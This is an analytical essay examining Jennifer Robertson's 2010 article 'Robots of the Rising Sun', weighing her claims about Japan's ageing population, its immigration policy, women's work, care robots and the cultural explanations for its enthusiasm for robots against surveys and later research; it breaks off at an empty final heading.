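# Jennifer Robertson's "Robots of the Rising Sun": an essay on why Japan invests in humanoid robots

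## The essay's main argument: population, women and immigration

"Robots of the Rising Sun" is an essay on why Japan puts so much money and hope into humanoid robots, machines with a roughly human body (head, arms, torso, legs) meant to work in places built for people. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson published it in September 2010 in The American Interest, a Washington foreign-policy magazine. Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, introduces her as professor emerita of anthropology and the history of art at the University of Michigan. Robertson argues that Japan has too few children and will soon have too few workers, and that its politicians like robots because they would let the country avoid two other remedies, large-scale immigration and a change in the position of women.

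Robertson concludes that many people in Japan, especially older people and right-wing politicians, would rather have humanoid robots than foreign workers. She bases this on several years of fieldwork in Japan, during which she visited robotics laboratories and talked with roboticists, ministry bureaucrats, company officials, academics and consumers. She also read data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), a main sponsor of robot research, and a growing literature on household robots in Japanese and English. She doesn't say how many interviews she did and quotes no politician on immigration, so readers have to take this conclusion largely on her authority.

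### The shrinking population and the 600,000 immigrants

The demographic facts are the best-supported part of Robertson's argument. She puts the birthrate at about 1.3 children per married woman. Over 21 percent of the population of nearly 127.7 million is above 65, and she expects that share to pass 40 percent by 2050. She cites Ministry of Health projections that the population will fall below 111 million by 2035 and below 90 million by 2055. The 2055 figure matches the 89.93 million that Japan's national population institute projected in December 2006. Smil's *The Unprecedented Shift in Japan's Population* reports that two national newspapers found that projection "shocking". Japan has also aged unusually fast. The share of people aged 65 and over took 24 years to double from 7 to 14 percent, compared with 126 years in France, according to the demographer Tsuya.

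Robertson's immigration argument depends on an estimate that Japan would need more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labour force at its 1995 level of 87.2 million. She dates the estimate to 1995 and names no source, but both numbers appear in the United Nations Population Division's *Replacement Migration* (2001). That study uses 1995 only as the starting point of its calculation and came out on 17 March 2000, according to the United Nations announcement, *New Report on Replacement Migration Issued by UN Population Division* (2000).

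Replacement migration is the immigration a country would need to offset a decline in its total or working-age population. The UN demographers first projected that, without migration, the number of people aged 15 to 64 in Japan would fall from 87.2 million in 1995 to 57.1 million in 2050. They then calculated how many migrants would keep the number at 87.2 million throughout, allowing for migrants growing old and having children. The total was 33.5 million over 55 years, or about 609,000 a year. The average for 2000 to 2050 alone is 647,000 a year, so "more than 600,000" is correct for either period.

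The 87.2 million people Robertson calls the labour force are actually the working-age population, everyone between 15 and 64. The labour force includes only those who have a job or are looking for one. The difference matters especially to her argument because much of it consists of women who are not in paid work, the people she thinks Japan neglects. Calling all 87.2 million a labour force counts these women as if they were already working.

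The UN demographers ran the same exercise for other goals, with very different results for Japan:

| What Japan would hold constant | Immigrants needed | Average per year | Immigrants and their descendants in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population, at its 2005 peak | 17 million | 381,000 (from 2005) | 17.7% of the population |
| Number of people aged 15 to 64, as in 1995 | 33.5 million | 609,000 | 30% |
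| People aged 15 to 64 for each person of 65 or over, as in 1995 | 553 million | 10 million | 87% |

Even 609,000 immigrants a year would not stop Japan from ageing. In 1995 there were 4.8 people of working age for each person aged 65 or over. By 2050 that ratio would fall to 1.7 without immigration, or to 2.2 with 609,000 immigrants a year. The United Nations Population Division called its scenarios hypothetical and said they were "not meant to be recommendations in any way".

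Robertson is a little unfair to Japan's politicians when she remarks that the "forecast" has had little effect on reality. The scenario involved 609,000 immigrants a year, a figure that a columnist in The Japan Times understandably called inconceivable. Japan had about 1.69 million foreign residents in 2000, and the scenario would have added more than a third of that number every year. Rejecting immigration on that scale is weak evidence of hostility to foreigners. However, her argument depends only on the more modest claim that politicians would rather pay for machines than let immigration rise by much at all.

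### Why robots came first

Robertson sees three ways for Japan to deal with a shortage of workers. It can automate, it can admit foreigners, or its leaders can "stop disregarding women as a talented and vital labor force". Her argument is strongest as a comparison of what the people in charge would lose under each option.

Automation requires the least change. After the war Japan had already chosen machines over migrants to keep its factories going, so household robots continue a familiar policy. They also promise exports. Robertson reports that METI expects robots to dominate the world market this century as Japanese cars did forty years earlier. Shigeki Sugano, a professor of mechanical engineering at Waseda University in Tokyo, says in the essay that companion robots will be the next big industry after the car and the computer, because the whole developed world is ageing. Sugano built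 Twendy-One, a humanoid caretaker robot unveiled in 2007, so he is not a neutral judge of the market. But the link between robots and population was also official policy. A Japan Economic Foundation article on METI's plans, which draws on a committee report of May 2006, lists the falling birthrate, ageing and a shrinking workforce as problems that robots might help to solve.

Immigration is politically contentious. Sugano told Robertson that free trade agreements of 2002 to 2006 had met persistent opposition because they proposed to "import" foreign labour. Robertson also cites METI survey data showing that old people would most like their own children to look after them, but would choose a robot over a foreigner. Her explanation is that robots bring no cultural differences or memories of the war into the home, as workers from the Asian countries that Japan once occupied might.

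Robertson also connects robots to national identity. Many Japanese think of their country as ethnically homogeneous. Robertson calls this a myth, and lists the Ainu of the north, Okinawans, and resident Koreans and Chinese among the groups that disprove it. The myth is easier to maintain when there are few newcomers. On her account, robots help maintain it because they do the work without adding a minority, so nobody has to revise their idea of who the Japanese are. Robots could have this effect even if no minister intended it, and the essay gives better support for the effect than for the motive.

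The remaining choice, women's work, would change Japanese homes and companies. Robertson quotes an analysis in which women's participation in the labour market fell from 55 percent in 1965 to 49 percent in 2006, while it rose in many other industrial countries. Since 2000, the share of married women under fifty working full-time had also fallen, and the share working part-time had risen. An overall participation rate usually includes women past retirement age, so an ageing population lowers it by itself, and the six-point drop probably makes the situation look worse than it was. Still, the lack of any clear rise over forty years supports her argument. She complains that most pundits don't address discrimination against women and instead blame them for having too few babies.

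Robertson's essay also contains material for a commercial explanation. The government might pay for robots simply because it hopes to sell them, as Japan had sold cars. This is compatible with her explanation, but it accounts for much of the spending without any reference to the government's views on immigration or the role of wives. Her list of remedies should also include longer working lives, though the change would be drastic. The UN study calculated that Japan could keep its 1995 ratio of workers to pensioners in 2050, with no immigration, if working age ended at about 77 instead of 65.

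### Innovation 25

The essay's main example is Innovation 25, a government plan for Japanese society and the household in 2025, which Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced in February 2007. Robertson reads it as a blueprint for a "robotic lifestyle" that is safe, secure and convenient. She admits that the reasoning she attributes to it may sound strange to Americans. Household robots would do chores and watch over small children and elderly in-laws, giving wives more time. Some of them would use that time to have children, which would raise the birthrate. Old people would stay at home with their families, so the newest technology would help multigenerational households survive. In a later piece, *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson calls this use of new machines to save an old order "retro-tech".

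Robertson writes that the Japanese government "predicts" that robots in the home will free women to become pregnant. The Government of Japan's *Long-term Strategic Guidelines “Innovation 25”* (2007) describes a 2025 in which robots linked to a home network have cut the time people spend on housework. But people use the hours they gain for local activities and self-development, and the passage does not mention babies. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the government supports women's employment and some immigration alongside robots. It expects economic growth from more women and older people in work, and calls it essential that women who want a job can make full use of their abilities. It also proposes letting highly skilled foreigners stay for about five years.

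This weakens the sharp choice the essay describes, but less than it might seem. The guidelines promise only "discussions" on child-care leave, and the foreigners they aim to attract for longer stays are researchers and specialists, not care workers for the elderly. The technology chapter describes multifunctional robots that would clean, wash and help with meals and baths in homes by about 2025. The Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007), which drafted the plan under Sanae Takaichi, then minister of state for innovation, likewise hoped that advanced nursing robots would ease the burden on family members. Takaichi has since become prime minister, and her cabinet's growth council chose AI robots for priority investment in March 2026, as Seisanzai Japan reported in *Japan targets JPY 20 trillion AI robot market by 2040* (2026).

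Robertson's chain of reasoning from housework to births probably owes more to another part of the plan. The council's chairman, Kurokawa, explained in *Interim report of “Innovation 25”* that the Japanese interim report contained a story about a day in the life of the "Innove Family" in 2025. The essay refers to an academic article in which Robertson had already analysed the plan and this family. Her reasoning is best read as an interpretation of what such a picture of family life implies, which an anthropologist can legitimately offer. Calling it a government prediction is a stronger claim, with no passage to support it.

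Robertson says that Innovation 25 earmarked $26 billion over ten years to promote robot technology, but it is doubtful that this much public money was set aside for robots. Her note for the passage cites her own article and a popular book, *Robots Will Rescue Japan*, but no budget. The guidelines promise funds "in line with the 3rd Science and Technology Basic Plan" for the whole research programme, from cancer treatment to earthquake prediction, without setting a sum for robots. Tao (2016) reports in *Japan planning to invest billions in service robots* that the government's 2015 robot strategy came with a pledge of about $1 billion for robotics projects up to 2020, or roughly $200 million a year. Robertson's figure would be $2.6 billion a year, thirteen times as much, under an earlier and vaguer plan. The $26 billion may have included private investment or other kinds of research, and the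 figure needs a better source before anyone repeats it.

### Children per wife and children per woman

Robertson gives the birthrate as 1.3 children "per married woman", a phrase that affects the essay's whole chain of argument. The usual measure, the total fertility rate, is the number of children an average woman, married or not, would have at current birth rates. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training's *Labor Situation in Japan and Its Analysis* gives this rate as 1.26 in 2005 and 1.42 in 2014. Robertson's 1.3 is clearly the total fertility rate, mislabelled.

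Married couples had far more children than 1.3. In the 2010 National Fertility Survey, by the same population institute that made the 2055 projection, couples married for 15 to 19 years had 1.96 children on average. Only about one in fifty Japanese births happens outside marriage, so a large part of the shortfall came from women who married late or not at all.

The two figures are not quite comparable. Those couples married in the early 1990s, whereas the total fertility rate measures one year's births and falls when women postpone marriage, even if they have children later. Couples who married after them may also have smaller families. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 1.96 is large enough to matter.

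In Innovation 25, as Robertson describes the plan, a wife would have a baby if a robot did the laundry. If the robots worked perfectly and couples had an average of 2.2 children instead of 1.96, births would rise by about 12 percent. If nothing else changed, the birthrate would go from 1.3 to roughly 1.46, still below the 2.1 or so needed to replace the population. The rate is low because so many women are single, so helping wives who already have two children cannot raise it much.

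Robots might still help if the prospect of less housework persuaded more people to marry. Robertson's later work seems to allow for this. In their review of her 2018 book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Shibe and Tebble describe the government as offering robots as a solution to low marriage rates as well as low birth rates, while neglecting day-care centres that would let women work outside the home. The argument then depends on why women stay single, and the essay's discussion of this is stronger than the statistic it cites.

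Robertson writes that economic pressure leads many women to live with their parents and work instead of marrying. The sociologist Masahiro Yamada named them, and some men, "parasite singles". Yet he also acknowledges that a woman who marries has to do all the housework and is likely to lose two thirds of her disposable income when she leaves her parents' home. Robertson finds it "a little hard to credit" that this is the women's fault. She also mentions a theory that late marriage and childlessness are a kind of protest, as in Aristophanes' comedy *Lysistrata*, where the women of Greece refuse sex until the men end a war. She does not commit herself to this theory, and the loss of income is a simpler explanation for much the same behaviour.

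She also cites causes listed by the New Japan Women's Association: the cost of educating children, too few public nurseries and after-school programmes, very long hours with unpaid overtime, and the replacement of regular employees with "just-in-time workers". A household robot looks like a partial remedy at best. It could wash the dishes and, if it were very good, might mind a toddler until the parents got home, but it would not pay the school fees, shorten a husband's working day or give a woman back the two thirds of her spending money. By mislabelling the birthrate, Robertson thus obscures the best evidence for her own view, since the problem is mostly what marriage and work offer women, and household robots would change little of that.

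## Whether robots have taken the place of migrant workers

Robertson's claim that old people in Japan would rather have a robot carer than a foreign one gives politicians a popular reason to prefer machines. She was still making it in 2016, six years after the essay, when she spoke at the University of Alaska Anchorage. The Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported the preference as a finding of national surveys and added that more than 80 percent wanted a robot caregiver of their own. A survey that supports this is surprisingly hard to find.

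### The missing survey

The essay credits the finding to METI and lists three works in a note. One is "Better than people", a December 2005 article from The Economist, which the campaigner Debito Arudou (2008) reprinted in full in *From the archives*. It opens with a joke about MARIE, who is gentle, inexpensive and good at telling medicine bottles apart, but Japanese patients find her hard to accept because she is a human being from the Philippines. The article asserts a "consensus among Japanese" that harmonious immigration is a fantasy. It contains no survey of old people, and the only government report it mentions is a forecast of the market for service robots.

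Robertson also cites a chapter by Shujiro Urata on Japan's free trade strategy, but that presumably supports her next sentence, about "importing" labour. The only source left for the survey is one page of a Japanese book on humanoid robots, edited by Seiji Matsumoto. She gives no date, sample, question or percentage for the survey. The claim shouldn't be given much weight until somebody produces METI's numbers.

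The polls that are easier to find cover attitudes to care robots but don't include a foreign carer as the alternative. (A care robot is any machine sold as helping to look after old or disabled people, whether or not it looks human.) In a 2013 Cabinet Office poll, about 65 percent of respondents said they would want a robot's help if they needed care. The care-home company ORIX Living, in *介護ロボットによる身体介護を約8割が肯定的* (2013), surveyed 1,238 people aged 40 and over and found about 80 percent positive about physical care by robots. When ORIX Living reported a similar figure in 2015, it explained that people need to be less considerate of a robot than of a human helper, which is a reason to prefer a robot to a Japanese carer as well as a foreign one.

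The 80 percent figure also depends on which answers count as positive. Nippon.com's *Over 80% of Japanese Would Welcome Robot Caregivers* describes a care provider's survey in which 13.1 percent said they would like care from robots. Another 71.2 percent would accept it if somebody recommended it, and 14.7 percent were opposed. The headline counts both of the first two groups as welcoming robots, and the figure in Robertson's talk may combine answers in the same way.

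People seem less keen on care robots when they can choose what a robot should do. Nippon Research Center's *ロボットについての全国調査* (2014), a national survey of people aged 15 to 79, asked where in daily life a robot would help. Cleaning came first with 51.3 percent and security second with 44.3 percent. Only 31.1 percent chose care, although people over 50 chose it more often.

Robertson has since become more careful about such polls. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist James Wright notes that she later cited government surveys in which many people opposed foreign carers, but also warned that surveys can be used to manipulate public opinion. The government's 2015 robot strategy gives some grounds for her warning. It set an official target of raising the share of people who want to use robots when providing care from 60 to 80 percent, so the government had a stake in what surveys found.

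Wright also questions the common belief that old Japanese people are xenophobic and refuse foreign carers. Many of the roboticists he met thought that foreigners would be hard to fit into Japanese care, but he found this view much less often among the staff and residents of the care home where he did his fieldwork. Still, Japanese carers and others told him that foreign carers could not be properly accepted because they did not know traditional Japanese songs, and singing was an important part of life in the home. This is a real objection, though foreign carers can learn the songs.

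### Three robots in one care home

Wright spent seven months in the home, a publicly funded institution in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo, which he calls Sakura. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Almost all the residents had some dementia or a serious physical disability. Anne Allison, reviewing Wright's book *Robots Won’t Save Japan* (2023), reports that the home tried three robots for six weeks each. Hug was a lifting machine, Paro was a robotic baby seal meant to comfort people, and Pepper was a small humanoid that helped with recreation.

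The care workers rejected Hug perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, as Wright explained to the anthropologist Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. Hug should have appealed to them most, because more than 80 percent of them reported back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. But they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved people "like a piece of luggage". All three robots also created work, because somebody had to fetch, clean, update and store them.

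Some residents enjoyed the robots, especially Paro, but the manager decided that none of them had saved enough labour, and the home didn't adopt them. It later bought robotic vacuum cleaners because nobody on the staff wanted to hoover and mop the floors. Managers, staff and robotics companies also gave Wright substantial evidence that several other homes had bought care robots and largely stopped using them within a few months.

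Robertson's essay treats robots and migrants as alternative ways to fill the same jobs. Wright thinks they are not mutually exclusive. At Sakura the robots took over some of the skilled parts of care, such as talking with residents and leading their activities, and left the staff with more manual work. He argues that a home organised like this could more easily employ migrants, because the remaining jobs require less Japanese and less knowledge of Japanese customs. However, these jobs would be worse and less secure for everyone who does them.

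The argument is plausible, but the observation at Sakura could not test it. Watching people work for seven months can show why staff leave a lifting machine in a cupboard, which a questionnaire probably would not reveal, but not how common this is or whether homes with robots later hire more foreigners. The trials were also short, and staff might have needed more than six weeks to get used to a new machine.

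For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021), Gabriele Vogt and Anne-Sophie König visited four other care facilities in 2019 and also found staff reluctant to use robots. Computers for keeping records saved more time than robots, and they can help foreign carers fill in patient records in Japanese. This supports Wright's idea, though with ordinary software instead of robots.

Unlike Robertson, Vogt and König also cite a politician who makes the argument she attributes to politicians. In February 2006, a senior member of parliament from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party told one of them that Japan would not need to open its doors to migrant workers because its success with robots and information technology would prevent any shortage of carers. One anonymous lawmaker does not speak for all politicians, but this remark is better evidence of motive than anything in Robertson's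 essay.

### Robots and hiring in 857 nursing homes

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka used a national survey of care providers to study how robots affect employment in general. They summarised their first results in *Robots and labour in the service sector* (2021). *Robots and labor in the service sector*, the latest version, by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (August 2026), still uses data from 2017. The share of nursing homes with any robot was 17.6 percent in 2016 and 26 percent in 2017, when the sample was 857 homes.

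Few of these machines resembled the ones in Robertson's essay. The most common were monitors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed or falls. 14.9 percent of homes had these, and 7.7 percent had lifting aids, the next most common type. Only 2.8 percent had a communication robot, the category that would include a humanoid such as Pepper.

Homes may buy robots because they cannot find staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. The economists therefore used differences in government subsidies. From 2015, prefectures could use central government money to help homes buy care robots, typically paying half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others none. If those plans affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, the economists could estimate the robots' effect by comparing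 staffing in more and less generous prefectures. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument.

The two methods give very different results:

| Difference associated with having robots | Simple comparison | Using subsidies as the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (could be chance) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more (weak evidence) | 26% more |
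| Homes reporting trouble keeping staff | 2 points fewer (could be chance) | 26 points fewer |
| Homes employing foreign workers | 6 points more | 4 points fewer (could be chance) |

All the increase in staff came from non-regular employees, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. The survey did not record working hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues accept that the amount of labour, measured in full-time jobs, may not have changed. In 2021 they also reported that robots modestly reduced nurses' monthly wages, perhaps because monitors reduced night rounds or more nurses went part-time. This is close to Wright's worry about less secure work, although he arrived at it differently.

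The estimated effects are large enough to call for caution. The estimate for non-regular care workers is 1.06 on a logarithmic scale, which the economists describe as roughly a doubling, but it actually means that the number nearly triples. That seems a large effect for a few bed monitors. Prefectures that planned to subsidise many robots may also have helped their nursing homes in other ways. The economists adjust for other subsidies to attract workers and find that prefectures with and without robot subsidies looked similar beforehand, but no statistical test can prove that the subsidies worked only through robots.

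Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) overstates the evidence. The summary describes a comparison of "staffing trends", but the survey samples different homes each year, so nobody could compare the same home before and after it bought a robot.

The same economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), later followed individual homes from 2020 to 2022. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, they again found more staff and better retention in homes that adopted robots. Staff in these homes also restrained residents less often, and fewer residents had pressure sores. But the study has no instrumental variable, so better management could explain both the robots and the better care. In a research brief based on the study, Lee and colleagues also report that robots meant to help residents move about were associated with more falls.

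The result on foreign workers matters most for Robertson's argument. In 2017, 20.8 percent of homes with robots employed foreigners, compared with 14.3 percent of homes without. Homes with robots were also more likely to plan to hire foreigners (40.5 percent versus 29.7 percent). If managers bought robots to avoid hiring foreigners, one would expect the opposite. Homes that are short of staff or well run probably try every available option.

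When the economists use the subsidies to isolate the effect of robots, the difference disappears, and they conclude that the link does not appear to be causal. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 30 percentage points fewer homes with foreign workers to 22 points more, a wide range given that only about 16 percent of homes employ any foreigners. The study found no sign that robots replaced migrants in nursing homes, but it cannot rule that out.

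### What Japan did instead

The essay was already a little out of date when it appeared. It does not mention that 208 Indonesian nurses and carers had arrived in Japan two years earlier, in August 2008, under the kind of trade agreement that Sugano told Robertson had met strong opposition. It also does not mention a group of ruling-party politicians who, according to a Reuters report that Arudou reproduces, wanted immigrants to make up 10 percent of the population within fifty years.

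The conditions were hard, which fits her argument better. The Indonesians had six months to study Japanese before they started full-time work, and then three or four years to pass the national examination or go home. Hidenori Sakanaka, a former head of the Tokyo immigration bureau, predicted that almost nobody would pass. According to Eggleston and colleagues, a substantial share of the migrant nurses who passed between 2008 and 2019 later left Japan.

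Since Robertson published her essay in September 2010, Japan has admitted far more foreign workers than it would lead readers to expect. The labour ministry counted about 650,000 in October 2010 and 2.3 million in October 2024, an average increase of nearly 120,000 a year. This is only about a fifth of the 609,000 immigrants a year in the United Nations scenario she cites, although the two figures are not quite comparable because the ministry counts only people in work.

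As part of this change, the government opened its trainee programme for foreigners to care work in 2017, and in 2019 it introduced the Specified Skilled Worker visa for industries short of labour, including care. In 2024 it raised the limit on these visas to 820,000 over five years, with 135,000 places for carers. By October that year, about 116,000 foreigners worked in health care and welfare. The number is growing quickly, but it is small compared with the expected shortage of carers, which Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* puts at 570,000 by 2040.

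Robertson could reply, with some justification, that politicians admitted migrant workers only because the robots never came. When Abe's government introduced the new visa, he insisted that it was not an immigration policy, and most people who received it could not at first bring their families or stay for more than five years. The wish for workers who do not become a permanent minority fits her account of national identity well. Hostility to immigration has also become more open. In July 2025 the Sanseito party won 14 seats in the upper house with the slogan "Japanese First", and when Takaichi became prime minister that October, she put a cabinet minister in charge of policy on foreigners. Robertson was right that immigration would remain contentious, but hostility to it did not keep migrant workers out.

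More women took jobs too, without household robots to do the laundry. On the measure Robertson quotes, women's participation in the labour market rose from 49 percent in 2006 to about 55 percent in 2024, back to its 1965 level. Among women aged 15 to 64, the share in work rose from about 60 percent in 2010 to 74 percent in 2024. More than half of the women who work for an employer are non-regular staff, so Robertson's complaint about how Japan treats women still applies.

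Household robots were supposed to increase births, but births in Japan fell by more than a third, from 1.07 million in 2010 to about 686,000 in 2024, and the total fertility rate dropped from 1.39 to 1.15. The decline does not show that housework has no effect on births, because the robots that were supposed to reduce it never reached people's homes.

### The robots that didn't arrive

Robertson writes that by 2016 each Japanese household would probably own at least one robot, and that the market for household robots would top 18.6 million units, a forecast she takes from a 2006 report by the research company Seed Planning. The two predictions are hard to reconcile. Japan had about 53 million households in 2015, so 18.6 million robots would be enough for roughly one in three. She does not say whether the figure is a total or sales in a single year. If it is annual sales, every household could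 have had a robot within three years.

For humanoids, the forecast was badly wrong on either reading. SoftBank began selling Pepper to Japanese households in 2015, and by the time it paused production in 2020 it had made only about 27,000, many of them for businesses or for export. Robotic vacuum cleaners sold much better, and counting them would make the forecast more accurate, but they cannot mind a toddler or look after an elderly in-law, the jobs that mattered to Robertson's argument.

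Most care homes did not adopt robots either. Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 care facilities, which found that only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot, and Wright thinks even fewer were using them. This is lower than the 26 percent for 2017, probably because the study covered more kinds of care provider, while the economists looked only at nursing homes. Wright told Danely that the visions of Innovation 25 had "not yet come to fruition".

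Sugano is still developing humanoid carers at Waseda. His laboratory's current robot, AIREC, weighs 150 kilograms and is designed to do housework and care. In early 2025 it could roll a man onto his side, as carers do to change a nappy or prevent pressure sores. Sugano told Reuters that February that he did not expect AIREC to be ready for hospitals and care homes until around 2030, and that it would cost at least 10 million yen, or about $67,000. AI has improved so quickly since then that it may be ready sooner, but a robot that lifts frail people also has to be strong, gentle and very reliable. If AIREC does reach care homes in 2030, that will be more than twenty years after Sugano unveiled Twendy-One.

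## Whether Japanese culture explains the acceptance of robots

A shortage of workers may explain why Japan's government wants humanoid robots, but not why the public would welcome them. Robertson believes the Japanese public welcomes robots more than people in any other rich country do, and she looks for the reason in religion and popular culture. The 2005 Economist article cited in her notes had already given both explanations. Her version in The American Interest is fuller, and she uses it to argue that Japan is moving towards a "posthuman" society, in which humans and machines are reconciled or even merged.

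### Shinto, dolls and Astro Boy

Robertson starts with Shinto, Japan's native religion, in which vital forces called kami are present in trees, streams, rocks, animals and people. She adds that kami are also present in things people make, such as dolls, cars and robots. She says Europeans and Americans separate the living from the non-living much more sharply and think only living things have a soul or a self.

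Robertson finds the same attitude in *inochi*, the Japanese word for life. It can mean a power that passes from one generation to the next, the time between birth and death, or the most essential quality of something, including a manufactured object such as a puppet. From this last meaning, she concludes that robots are living things in the Shinto universe. A dictionary definition is weak support for that conclusion, since English speakers talk about the life of a battery without thinking that the battery is alive.

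Robertson also argues that entertainment made robots familiar. In the early 17th century, Japanese craftsmen were building karakuri, mechanical dolls that could carry tea to a guest. In bunraku, the puppet theatre that began later that century, three operators move each main doll in full view of the audience, and she sees this as an early partnership between human and machine. Osamu Tezuka's friendly robot hero, Astro Boy, appeared after the Second World War. Western audiences, by contrast, saw menacing characters such as the Terminator, the machines of the Matrix films and the murderous doll Chucky.

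Robertson's examples are selective. She dates Japan's robot boom to 1924, when a Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that gave robots their name. She describes the play's factory-made slaves but leaves out that they rise up and destroy humanity. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, point out that Astro Boy's story is also darker than she suggests, since his inventor builds him to replace a son and then rejects him. They also name American films with robot heroes, such as *Short Circuit* and *Bicentennial Man*.

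The Japanese researchers interviewed by MacDorman and colleagues often cited Shinto animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects, as a reason Japan accepts robots, but none of them admitted to believing in it. Two of the country's best-known roboticists, Masahiro Mori and Hiroshi Ishiguro, have dismissed the connection with Shinto altogether. Robertson's religious explanation may still be right, because people can pick up habits from a religion they don't believe in, but her essay offers no evidence of such habits.

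### The Tamagotchi

Robertson's most unusual cultural claim is that children who obey a toy, the Tamagotchi, will as adults find it normal to take instructions from a humanoid robot. The Tamagotchi, which the company Bandai launched in 1996, is an egg-sized video game containing a virtual pet. Its owner has to feed it, play with it, groom it and give it medicine, or it dies, on average after ten days. The owner can't switch it off, and has to find someone else to look after it when busy. Robertson believes that Bandai deliberately designed it this way as "affective blackmail".

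Robertson's evidence is that 3 percent of Japanese people, more than three million, owned a Tamagotchi in the year it appeared, and that Bandai still marketed it as a living creature. She cites no Bandai document about the company's intentions and no study of the children. A child of eight in 1996 was 22 by 2010, so researchers could have asked former owners and non-owners how they felt about robots.

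The reasoning is also weak, and this is probably the least convincing argument in the essay. Looking after a creature that beeps when it is hungry is different from accepting orders, just as parents who respond to a crying baby are not being trained to obey. Robertson herself says that owners were "of all ages", so many of them were not impressionable children. The toy also sold in very large numbers in the United States, where she says humanoids make people uneasy.

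### Enhanced people and humanlike robots

Robertson expects the Japanese to accept machines in their bodies as readily as in their homes. She uses the term "eugenic cybernetics" for robot technology that enhances people's physical and mental abilities. It could counteract ageing or compensate for a disability, and the wearable robot suits she mentions are an early example. She writes that Americans have got used to artificial hips and laser eye surgery, but that the Japanese are prepared for much more invasive changes.

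The term "eugenic cybernetics" is loaded. Eugenics usually means trying to improve a population by influencing who has children, but Robertson's definition has nothing to do with heredity. It would include a powered suit that helps a paralysed man walk. She does call the practice a form of "managed social engineering", which hints at a state deciding what kind of people it wants, but she doesn't describe any such policy.

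Robertson's two main examples are robots made to be more like people. HRP-4C is a gynoid, a robot built to look like a woman, which Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) unveiled in March 2009. It is 158 centimetres tall and weighs 43 kilograms. Its makers based its proportions on a database of young Japanese women, its movements on recordings of women and its silicone face on a composite photograph of five female employees. It appeared at a Tokyo fashion show that month. Robertson argues that a robot given human features is as much a cyborg, a hybrid of human and machine, as a person given a mechanical arm.

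Robertson is more persuasive about what the designers thought a woman should look like. HRP-4C is supposed to have average proportions, yet it weighs about ten kilograms less than the average Japanese woman, and its plastic body emphasises its breasts and buttocks. This fits her wider complaint that new robots preserve old ideas about women. Her suggestion that HRP-4C might be a "replacement" for the human female is harder to take seriously, since she notes herself that the developers had the entertainment industry in mind.

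The other example, CB2, is a child robot that the Japan Science and Technology Agency presented in June 2007. It is 1.2 meters tall, weighs 33 kilograms and moves like a child aged one to three. It has 56 actuators in place of muscles, 197 touch sensors, cameras for eyes and artificial vocal cords. The researchers wanted to use it to study how children learn to move, communicate and recognise things. Their approach is based on the theory of embodied intelligence, the idea that a mind develops through a body's contact with its surroundings and can't exist as an abstract program.

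Robertson adds that the roboticists hoped eventually to create an intelligent "robo species". She also says that Japan is more active than any other country in trying to merge humans and machines, but she doesn't compare it with others to support this. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted such a merger in a bestseller five years earlier. CB2 is better evidence of an interest in child development than of an interest in such a merger.

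### Who built the robot culture

Another explanation is that researchers, companies and the state created Japan's love of robots, largely out of older cultural material. Selma Šabanović (2014) argues this in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, based on four months in 2005 working in the AIST laboratory that developed the robotic seal Paro, and on interviews with 25 researchers at sixteen other laboratories.

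Robertson draws on historians' idea of an invented tradition, a recent practice that people present as ancient. Her clearest example is karakuri, dolls that had fallen into relative obscurity before they resurfaced in the 1960s as an answer to the charge that Japan merely developed other countries' inventions. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, the organisers displayed karakuri at the entrance to the robot pavilion as ancestors of the machines inside. Robots also weren't always portrayed as friendly in Japan, where popular pictures in the 1930s showed threatening robots arriving from abroad.

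Šabanović also watched roboticists choose which parts of their culture to use. The AIST team building HRP-2, an earlier humanoid, considered copying Astro Boy and had his blueprints on an office wall. They rejected him mainly because his slim, round body left too little room for the parts, but they also worried that people would object to making a boy work. Instead they hired an artist from *Patlabor*, an animated series in which robots do municipal and industrial jobs. HRP-2 later performed a folk dance, officially to preserve tradition. The engineers saw the dance as a first step towards harder tasks, and the team had spent six years failing to find a commercial use for the robot.

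Foreigners help sustain the cultural explanation by asking for it. In *Humanoid robots, culture and history* (2011), the Waseda roboticist Atsuo Takanishi recalls that people abroad often ask why Japan concentrates on humanoids, and he attributes this focus to Japan's "unique national color" and history. He has also suggested that Japanese people process natural sounds in the left half of the brain, and that this helps them form relationships with objects.

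Kovacic (2018), in *The making of national robot history in Japan*, argues that firms and government also give robots a "lineage" by linking them to *monozukuri*, a word for manufacturing that also suggests traditional craftsmanship. In 2005, Toshiba celebrated its 130th anniversary with an event at the National Science Museum about a "DNA of passion" that began with a famous 19th-century clock. The company later claimed to have inherited 140 unbroken years of monozukuri DNA. Kovacic connects such stories to theories of "Japaneseness", which hold that the Japanese share a single, unique character.

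This is good evidence about the people who make and promote robots, but neither scholar set out to measure public opinion. Šabanović interviewed her subjects in English, which she admits may have prompted them to explain their culture to a foreigner, although she found the same themes in their publications. An invented tradition can also have a real effect on people. Many Scottish clan tartans date from the 19th century, and people still wear them with real feeling. Some Japanese engineers say that Astro Boy made them want to build robots, and they are probably not all making it up.

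### Attitudes in Japan and elsewhere

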